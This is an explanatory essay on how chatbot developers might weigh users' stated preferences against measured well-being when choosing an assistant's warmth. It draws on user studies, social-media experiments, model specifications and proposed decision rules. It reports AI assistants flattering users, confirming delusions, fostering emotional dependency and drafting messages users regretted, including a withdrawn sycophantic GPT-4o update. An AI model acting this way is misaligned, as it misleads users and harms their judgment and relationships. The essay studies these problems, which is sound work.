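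| Risk | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI | Between the other two rates |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

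Milder cases were more common, especially in personal conversations. The classifier found at least moderate risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. A developer's choice of how warm to make an assistant therefore mainly affects personal conversations. Users in these conversations often asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and the AI labelled their partners toxic or wrote complete messages for them to send. It seldom invented facts, and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed.

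Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when a conversation showed that something had actually gone wrong. Some people sent a message the AI had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them. Conversations showing such distorted actions or value judgments received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations where people had adopted a false belief were still rated above average, and most people who acted on such beliefs kept believing them. Users can mark a conversation down only for harm they have noticed, as with the shopping advice Liang and colleagues tested.

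There are other possible explanations for the high ratings. People who dislike being agreed with may leave early without rating anything, while those who enjoy it have long conversations and then give a thumbs-up. Topic could also affect ratings, since a programmer whose code fails has reason to complain, but the researchers report that the pattern was consistent across topics. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case a desire theorist might object less.

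The classification is also rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except severe cases. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed people who regretted something later and never mentioned it. A classifier could also flag a conversation in which someone asked for help with a difficult message and got exactly the words he was looking for.

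High ratings matter more if developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. This hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. The bias in users' raw ratings had therefore not carried over strongly into this model, but using it to select replies did not make disempowering ones less common either.

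Anthropic later sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance. It studied how often Claude flattered people in these conversations and used the results when training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Six months with Claude

Transcripts show little about how people's lives are going, so Anthropic also asked its users directly. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), 2,192 Claude users completed a survey in March 2026, and 624 of them took it again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction, confidence in their own capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. A version of Claude also interviewed them, and the researchers linked their answers to records of their Claude use.

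It also measured how deliberately people used AI, meaning whether they turned to it by choice or from habit and whether they felt in control of how much they used it. People who used it more deliberately scored higher on all four measures of well-being. The correlation was strongest with self-knowledge, at 0.36 according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). This link is noticeable, but the two measures share only about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared), which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

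How much people used Claude.ai, measured in minutes, active days or conversations, was unrelated to any of the four measures, and HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports no sign of lower well-being even among the heaviest 1% of users. Perhaps some heavy users found Claude useful and others couldn't stop, and the effects cancelled out in the average. Anthropic's questions about habit and control are fairly close to those Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for telling these two groups apart.

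The link with deliberate use doesn't show that using AI deliberately makes anyone better off. Someone whose life is in order may find it easier to be deliberate about everything, including chatbots. The same people also reported both their deliberate use and their self-knowledge in one questionnaire, and those who like to think they know their own minds will tend to score well on both. Anews reports that Anthropic says it cannot tell whether AI use affects well-being, well-being affects AI use, or something else affects both.

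Diario TI's *Anthropic: cómo se usa la IA importa más que cuánto* lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge. The study had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and subscribers were over-represented. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28% of participants completed the second survey, and people who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out, so the follow-up may have lost many of those who had decided it was bad for them. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also ran the study, without outside review.

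About 70% of participants said in March that their lives were going well or very well, which is similar to figures for the general public. This is mildly reassuring, but the surveys asked different questions, and people who can afford a subscription might do better than average anyway. The figure could easily be the same even if using Claude had made participants slightly worse off.

### Feeling less capable

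The only measure that changed significantly over the six months was confidence in one's capabilities, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Agreement fell most for the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, so Anthropic interprets the change to mean that people feel they are progressing more slowly, not that they are losing ability.

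Changes in Claude use did not explain the fall. If anything, people who used Claude more became slightly more confident. September is also when many young adults start a course or a first job, which can make anyone feel less competent. Including a group of young non-users would have shown whether they also felt less competent. Anthropic is planning a study of young people that includes some who do not use Claude.

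In the interviews, 80% of those asked about skills named at least one they had improved or newly learned, and 15% named one that had got worse, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026). A quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds named a skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. The skills people lost included programming, writing, close reading and memory. Huxiu reports that 69% of the new skills depended on AI.

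People who said they had lost a skill rated their relationships lower, but not their capabilities. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI among their own capabilities. If so, the survey could miss a loss of competence, just as the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned. Anthropic would have to test people's skills without the assistant to find out.

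Claude also changed during the study. HuffPost Greece reports that 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained flattering replies in the spring, compared with 1% and 0.5% by September. People who hear less praise might feel less capable even if they are just as capable as before. This is only a guess, but people's views of themselves are hard to interpret when the product that may be influencing them keeps changing.

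Only 4% of participants said that AI had replaced some of their contact with people, while 48% saw no change in their relationships. Others used it to work through their feelings (10%) or to prepare for difficult conversations (8%). But most used Claude as a tool, so these figures may be a poor guide to people who come to a chatbot mainly for company.

### Users of a companion app

Character.AI attracts many such people. Before the follow-up survey described earlier, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon published *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which examined 1,131 of the app's users at one point in time. Of these, 244 also donated their chat histories, which totaled more than 400,000 messages.

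People with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship, and people who used it for companionship reported lower well-being. The link to lower well-being was stronger among those who used the app intensively, told it more about themselves or had little support from other people. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, heavy use was not linked to well-being.

The difference could arise because people use the two products for different purposes. Someone may use Claude to work on spreadsheets, but people usually talk to a chatbot playing a boyfriend for company, which they tend to seek when they lack it. The Stanford result could therefore come from lonely people choosing the app, from the app making people lonelier, or from both, and even the follow-up a year later could not show which.

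A simple question about motives can be misleading. Only about one in eight participants in the study gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner when writing in their own words. Some may have been embarrassed to tick "companionship". Others may have started using the app for entertainment and continued for another reason, in which case an honest answer before they started would no longer have been true within a few months.

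### Paying people to leave Facebook

None of these studies could show what AI users' lives would have been like without the product. Economists have found this out for social media by paying people to stop using it.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61% who had asked for less than $102 and paid them $102 to deactivate, while the rest of that group carried on as usual.

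People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. They reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than those who had stayed.

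So people demanded a substantial sum to give up Facebook, even though on average it made them feel slightly worse. They may reasonably have accepted a little less happiness in exchange for news, event invitations and contact with distant relatives. But after a month without Facebook, many chose to use it less, and on average they put a lower price on it than before, which suggests that some of them had overvalued it. To form an informed preference, people need to experience the alternative as well as the product, and regular users seldom do.

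The effect on well-being was small, and it may be smaller for other people. A later experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found that deactivation improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The 2018 experiment also left out the 39% who wanted the most money to deactivate Facebook. They may have benefited most from it or been the most dependent on it. The same question arises about the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

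In the British trial, the confidence intervals ruled out warm models harming either emotional or social health by as much as 0.09 standard deviations over four weeks. Adding warmth to an assistant therefore seems to have done less harm in a month than Facebook did. But both groups in the trial were talking to an AI, so it didn't measure the effect of having an assistant at all. Researchers could measure that as they did for Facebook, by paying regular users of an assistant to go without it for a month.

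### Products that people use but would rather not have

Someone can also use a product sensibly, get real value from it and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, to have most students at their university, including them, leave at the same time. The students had a reason to be honest because the researchers might act on their answers.

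| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The first row shows that the students valued both apps by the usual economic measure. The second shows that, on average, they would have preferred that everyone leave. Someone who is the only one without TikTok misses jokes and plans, and much of the value students placed on the apps came from avoiding that. After accounting for the harm of being left out, the researchers estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

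Researchers could not have discovered this from records of use, because the students behaved the same way as people who loved the app. They had to ask the students about a world in which the product did not exist. Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked Americans a similar question about future AI, but the students knew the apps well and had money at stake. However, the students only predicted how they would feel if everyone left, which most of them had never experienced.

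### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

Developers can also ask users about each piece of content. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter in February 2023, when its main feed ranked posts largely by how likely users were to click, reply or like. They collected posts from each participant's main feed and from a feed that showed the newest posts first. They then asked participants about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

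Among political posts, 62% of those in the engagement-ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed. Participants said the political posts picked by the engagement algorithm made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these posts to the alternatives. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts, so clicks did give some indication of what people wanted.

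The researchers then re-sorted the same posts by how much each participant had said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed contained less anger and less hostility to political opponents, but also fewer posts from those opponents, which could leave people more isolated among those who agree with them. Someone who puts comfort first would probably choose this feed, but someone who values knowing what opponents think might not. The researchers only rearranged posts that participants had already seen. Nobody used the re-sorted feed, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept using it or been better off.

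### From feeds to assistants

Thumbs-up ratings of an assistant resemble likes on a post, since both are quick reactions to what pleases people at that moment. The study of Twitter suggests also asking, "Do you want more replies like this?" An assistant can also take direct instructions, such as "don't flatter me", which a feed in 2023 could not. In December 2026, Anthropic was testing a feature that lets people say how they want Claude to interact with them and saves their answer, partly to see whether this leads them to use Claude more deliberately.

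Hostility between political groups may matter less for assistants, since most conversations involve only one person. But that privacy also means that if an assistant tells a man his colleagues are plotting against him, there may be nobody else to object, as thousands of people can when an angry post spreads. Assistants also do practical work, so a developer can often check whether the code ran or the form was submitted. There is no such check for an evening of scrolling, or for much of what a warm assistant offers.

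The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe depends on other people using the product. A lonely man who gives up his warm assistant isn't left out of anything his peers are doing, so we might expect few users to keep using such an assistant while wishing it were abolished for everyone. At work the pressure is much closer to what the students felt. One participant in Anthropic's study told the interviewer that he missed writing code but that there was no going back. Judging by his usage records, he would seem to be a satisfied customer, and he might well have said yes if a survey had asked only whether he wanted a better coding assistant.

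## How much weight survey answers should carry against measured welfare

A developer's survey and trial can conflict even when both are done carefully. For example, people may ask for a warm assistant, and some of them may fare worse with it. More data can reduce the doubt about either result, but the developer still has to decide which one to act on.

### The case for asking first

Prospective users know things about themselves that a developer cannot observe before release. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, a question that took a few seconds identified the people who would be much happier with emotional support from an AI than from a stranger. People can also describe their goals. If a man wants to spend fewer evenings on his phone, usage records will show how long he talked to the assistant, but not that he had hoped to talk less.

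Asking users what they want also respects their autonomy, or authority over their own lives. Doctors ask for a patient's consent even though the patient knows less medicine, and a developer can owe users a say even if they are bad at predicting what will benefit them. But this is a stronger argument for letting each user choose a setting than for surveying users. If 60% of respondents want a warm assistant and the developer gives one to everyone, the other 40% have no more control over their own assistant than if nobody had asked.

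People may also accept a default they dislike if they think they had a fair say in it, but one survey cannot provide much legitimacy of this kind. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with governments, which need the continuing consent of their citizens, who must be able to withdraw it. On this view, a favourable survey only gives a developer permission to start.

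Asking people before release can reveal objections while they are still easy to address. A developer needs a representative sample to learn whether most people want a warm assistant, but a single respondent can point out that an assistant that remembers personal details might ask a new widow how her husband is. The developer can then test for that problem, so it would be a mistake to discard an objection because only 2% of people raised it.

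### Objections to relying on the answers

People who have never used a product may not know what they are asking for, but developers can inform them and ask again. Some questions also need little experience. Someone can know that she doesn't want to be flattered without having used a flattering chatbot. Measured welfare has gaps too, since the randomized trials described earlier lasted about a month at most. If respondents can't foresee their second year with an assistant, developers have no trial of that year to use instead.

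Surveys of users also leave out everyone else the product affects. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received agreeable replies became less willing to apologise after a quarrel, but no one surveyed the other person in the quarrel. A developer can address this by also surveying partners, parents and teachers. Trials usually leave these people out too, because they measure only participants' welfare.

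A company can also use surveys selectively, by wording questions to get the answer it wants or publishing only the results it likes. Selective use is a serious worry with welfare data too. From the British trial, one company could defend a warm model by citing the unchanged health scores, while a rival could attack it by citing the possible signs of dependency. Both kinds of evidence are more trustworthy if the developer publishes its questions, outcome measures and decision rule before collecting any data.

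### Who decides what is good for users

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Suppose a lonely man has read about the risks of a warm assistant and wants one anyway. If the developer refuses, he can fairly ask what authority a software company has to decide how he should spend his evenings. Nobody elected it, it knows very little about him, and he is the one harmed if it is wrong. The company may also have its own motives, such as avoiding lawsuits.

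The charge is weaker against a default, because the developer has to set one and a user who can change it in a few seconds has lost little. It is also weaker when the developer is protecting children or third parties. And if the assistant is built to keep the man talking after he meant to stop, limiting that behaviour may help him carry out his own plan.

If a warm assistant harmed one user in 23, withdrawing it would also take it away from the 22 it would not have harmed. This would restrict those 22 to protect someone else, which is more like a speed limit than refusing to serve a drunk customer. But nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed, so a developer can ask all of them whether they would accept a 1-in-23 chance of harm in return for a warmer assistant.

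Developers already make judgments of this kind. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its models, tells Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery and not encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, for example because they need some code but don't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. The document also warns against paternalism and moralising, and says it is hard to determine how much latitude users should have.

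Anthropic's standard, what a person "would endorse on reflection", is close to an informed preference, so it doesn't simply set welfare against what people want. But Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single conversation. A developer could improve these guesses by asking people who have used the product for months what they think of their own reliance on it. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. This would give those terms a source of authority outside the company, although human rights law is unlikely to specify how warm a chatbot should be.

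OpenAI puts more emphasis on choice, and its *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible. The assistant may politely push back if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect their final decision. It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the assistant says the free one may be enough. OpenAI has also said it intends to train for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. It explains that if its models followed the company's own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly.

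But OpenAI has made at least one such ruling. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It gave the section its highest level of authority, so users cannot override it. If ChatGPT follows the rules, an adult who wants an AI companion to replace other people cannot get one from it. This may well be a good rule, but it puts a judgment about welfare above what some users want.

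OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but this is weak evidence because people also return to products they are merely attached to.

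These commitments all concern what the companies aim for and how their models should behave, and a company can test a model's behaviour without learning how its users fare. For instance, Anthropic has published tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how often it tells people what they want to hear. Both behaviours matter to users' welfare, but the tests don't measure whether users become lonelier over time.

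No general law appears to require a developer to consult future users or measure their welfare before releasing a chatbot. Dai and colleagues mention three public documents, which they describe as high-level, that call for considering public feedback when monitoring AI after release: the European Union's AI Act, the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and an executive order from President Biden that is no longer in force. Stricter rules may apply to particular products, such as a chatbot sold as a medical treatment, and a developer would have to check the law wherever it operates.

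### Four decision rules

Since the law leaves developers so much room, they need a rule of their own for cases where people's answers and measured welfare conflict. Four candidates are:

- Follow the majority: do what most respondents want.
- Maximize measured welfare: choose whichever version leaves people better off on average.
- Choice above a floor: let each person choose, but remove any option that does serious harm.
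- Two vetoes: release a product only if most people want it and the trials show no harm.

A new feature can be wanted or unwanted, and beneficial or harmful. The rules handle the four combinations differently.

| | Wanted, beneficial | Wanted, harmful | Unwanted, beneficial | Unwanted, harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the majority | Release | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Maximize measured welfare | Release | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
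| Choice above a floor | Offer | Offer, unless the harm is serious | Offer | Offer, unless the harm is serious |
| Two vetoes | Release | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Users in the A/B test liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, so a developer following the majority would have released it, as OpenAI did. The update was probably harmful, though nobody measured the harm.

A maths tutor that gives hints instead of answers might benefit students even if most of them don't want it because they would rather get their homework done. A developer following the welfare rule would release it anyway. But students in a trial use whatever the researchers assign, while at home they can switch to a chatbot that gives the answers. The measured benefit of an unwanted product may therefore disappear once people are free to avoid it.

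The choice rule offers people something even when it is both unwanted and mildly harmful, on the reasoning that few will pick it and those who do have a right to. This works badly if the people who pick it are the ones it harms most. The rule also fails when people's choices affect each other. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied would have kept TikTok but preferred that nobody had it, and giving each of them a free choice would leave them all on it.

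Letting either the survey or the trial block a release is the most cautious rule, and it would block more good products as well as more bad ones. Suppose each check wrongly rejects one good product in five and misses one harmful product in five, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Using both checks would block 36% of good products (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) instead of 20%, and would let through 4% of harmful products instead of 20%. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, which would make both differences smaller.

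The two-veto rule also needs a fallback, because an assistant must have some tone. Vetoing a warm default means keeping a different one, which may never have been tested in a survey or a trial.

### The warm assistant under each rule

To see how much depends on the rule, suppose a developer expects a million users and surveys 1,000 prospective users about a warm and a cool assistant. These figures are invented.

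| Question | Warm | Cool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which do you want for yourself? | 60% | 40% |
| Which do you think would be better for you? | 45% | 55% |
| Which should be the default for everyone? | 38% | 62% |

The developer also has the estimate from the British trial, in which warmth led one extra person in 23 to enjoy the conversations less over time while growing sadder about losing them. If that rate held for a million users, giving everyone the warm version would produce about 43,000 more such people than giving everyone the cool one. The trial could not show how many of these people were worse off. If all of them were, warmth would harm one extra person in 23, and if only one in five were, it would harm one extra person in 115.

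The welfare rule needs a way to compare that harm with the pleasure people take in a warmer tone. Suppose that warmth is worth 1 unit a month to the average user and that each harmful case costs 50. If a share p of users come to harm, the average effect of warmth is

net benefit = 1 − 50p

Suppose the developer applies the choice rule by removing any option expected to harm more than one extra person in 100, and the two-veto rule by withholding warmth unless the evidence rules out that much harm.

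| Rule | Every case harmful (1 in 23) | One case in five harmful (1 in 115) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the majority | Warm or cool, depending on the question | The same |
| Maximize measured welfare | Cool (net benefit −1.2) | Warm (net benefit +0.6) |
| Choice above a floor | Cool only | Each user chooses |
| Two vetoes | Cool | Cool |

Most respondents want warmth for themselves, but most also want a cool default for everyone. A developer who follows the majority could satisfy both preferences with a cool default and an optional warm setting. Under majority rule, the estimate of harm can affect the decision only if the developer tells respondents about it before they answer.

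Under the welfare rule, the answer depends heavily on how much harm a harmful case does. The figure used here, 50 times the average user's gain, is invented. Warmth is worth having only if the harm is less than 23 times that gain on the first reading, or less than 115 times on the second. A developer unsure which reading is right can weight them by their probability. If the figure is 50, warmth is worth having only if the chance that every case is harmful is below about a third.

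The choice rule reduces harm by limiting warmth to people who want it. On the second reading, if the 60% who want warmth choose it, about 5,200 people come to harm, compared with 8,700 if everyone has it. But people who want warmth may be more susceptible. If they were twice as likely to come to harm as everyone else, about 6,500 of them would be harmed, which is 1.1% of those who chose warmth and just over the limit. A developer using this rule should therefore measure harm among the people who choose an option rather than among all users.

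The two-veto rule gives the same answer on both readings because the estimate is so imprecise. The trial's results were compatible with anything from almost no extra cases to about 9%, and a fifth of 9% is 1.8%, still over the 1% limit. A larger trial that produced the same estimate would need nearly 50 times as many people to bring the top of the range under 1%. Interviewing people who showed the pattern would be much cheaper. If no more than one in ten of them had come to harm, the top of the range would fall to 0.9% and the veto would no longer apply.

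The risk of making an ordinary assistant warmer may also differ from one in 23, because the British trial used deliberately cold models for comparison and fixed how long people talked.

For a tone setting, choice above a floor seems the most suitable of the four, because tastes differ and users can change their minds at any time. The developer still needs welfare evidence to set the floor and survey answers to choose the default. The two-vetoes approach makes more sense for features that users cannot switch off, or that affect people who never agreed to them.

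### From the first survey to release

A developer can gather the evidence for any of these rules in stages, starting with the cheapest. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators and key stakeholders first agree on which problems to tackle and what to improve. They also cite a process from the Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. For the warm assistant, these might include teenagers, isolated people and the partners of heavy users.

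The developer should run the first survey before respondents have seen the product. The survey should ask separately what they want, what they expect to do, what they think is good for them, and what they think should apply to everyone. It should include people who avoid chatbots, since some of them will become users. It should also ask how much time people plan to spend with the assistant, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest.

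The developer then briefs the same people and asks again. The briefing should explain the one-in-23 estimate along with the reasons to doubt it, and describe what people liked about warm models. Some respondents should answer twice without a briefing, for comparison.

The next step is a pilot lasting several weeks. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's first-order effects, such as whether its answers are accurate, from second-order effects, such as long-term changes in people's behavior. Developers can test first-order effects with fixed questions, but to learn about second-order effects they need to watch people use the system in real settings. In the pilot, the developer should randomly assign people to a warm assistant, a cool one or none, and let them use it as much or as little as they like. It should record loneliness and time spent with other people separately. If people stop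 using the assistant, the developer should pay them to answer the final questionnaire, since they may be the ones it suited least.

Such a pilot would have to be fairly large. If 25% of people showed the worrying pattern with a warm model and 21% with a cool one, as in Britain, each group would need about 1,500 people, by a rough calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A pilot with 100 people per group could still reveal practical problems, but a finding of "no significant harm" would be very weak evidence that there was no harm.

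Afterwards, the developer could withdraw the assistant for two weeks, then show people what they said at the start and how much they used it, and ask whether they would sign up again. People asked sooner may be reacting to the loss of a daily companion. Even after the break, hindsight can mislead, for example when people want to justify the time they spent, so these answers should only supplement the welfare measures.

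The whole sequence could take three or four months, and companies change their products faster than that. OpenAI's release notes describe five changes to the tone or conversational style of ChatGPT's everyday models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, too many for anyone to run a month-long trial of each. The company made the default personality more conversational in January, made replies more measured in February, and in March cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which may keep people reading for the wrong reasons.

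A more practical plan is to test a range of warmth levels once and treat later updates within that range as covered. Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can place different models on one scale of warmth. A new model would need a new pilot if it scored outside the range or if people started using it for a very different purpose.

### Turning participants' concerns into tests

People who take part before release usually have no way of knowing whether later versions will still meet their requests. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a record that software can read and outsiders can audit. It links each contribution to the changes it led to and to tests that anyone running the system can repeat.

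Suppose a participant in the briefing says that a warm assistant should never make her feel guilty for leaving. The developer records her comment, what she agreed to and how she was paid. It changes the model's instructions and links the change to her comment. It then writes a test in which 50 simulated users say goodnight in different ways, and raters check whether the assistant tries to keep them talking. The developer runs the same test on every later version, so a model that pleads with people to stay will fail even if nobody at the company remembers her comment.

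A similar test for sycophancy might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update before its release.

Mushkani adds two mechanisms. "Capability vouchers" let an authorised community representative ask for a feature to be paused, or allowed only if it passes certain tests. "Participation credits" record when a contributed test later proves useful, for example by catching a fault, so that the contributor can receive payment or recognition. The vouchers address the worry that consultation gives people no power, but because the ledger is not a legal instrument, they have force only where an organisation has agreed to honour them, for instance in a contract.

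Mushkani examined the public records of four participatory urban planning projects to see how much of this information already existed. Three explained how they had recruited people, but only one stated what participants were paid. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. He checked that software could process sample entries, but has not tried the ledger in a long-running system.

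He also warns that organisations may fill in the records for show, and that detailed records could expose participants. The main limitation for welfare is that the tests check only how a model behaves, so an assistant could pass every test of how it says goodnight and still leave its users with fewer friends.

### Public reports after release

Tests can cover only the problems somebody has thought of. To find the others, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". People who deal with an AI system report experiences they think were harmful, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

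Their model is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One report proves little because people fall ill for many reasons, so officials look for problems that are reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination at first looked like a general problem, but later analysis of the reports indicated that the added risk was mostly among younger men. A warm assistant could likewise have no effect on the average user but harm one group, and a trial of ordinary adults might miss that harm.

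Collecting complaints is not enough if nobody acts on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the companies concerned, which have to reply. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from such analysis.

Without a formal system, the problems that get attention are the ones that spread easily online. Screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery were often funny, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no company post specifically about those cases, though OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or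 emotional dependency.

Reports from family and friends would be especially useful for evaluating a warm assistant, because a person who believes something false, or who is happily dependent on a chatbot, has no reason to complain about it. Dai and colleagues allow for such reports, and give the example of someone whose partner has been told for two weeks that they are a "chosen one".

The reports would still need careful interpretation. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 people using the warm setting report that they can't stop, compared with 20 in every 100,000 using the cool one. Warmth may be causing the difference, people who struggle to stop may prefer the warm setting, or people using the warm setting may be more willing to report the problem. The developer would have a question worth testing in a trial and would know which users to recruit.

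Who runs the scheme also matters. A company that collects reports on its own product can compare them with its records and restore an earlier model the same day, but it can also ignore them. An outside body cannot see those records or change the model, so it has to rely on publicity or legal pressure. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.
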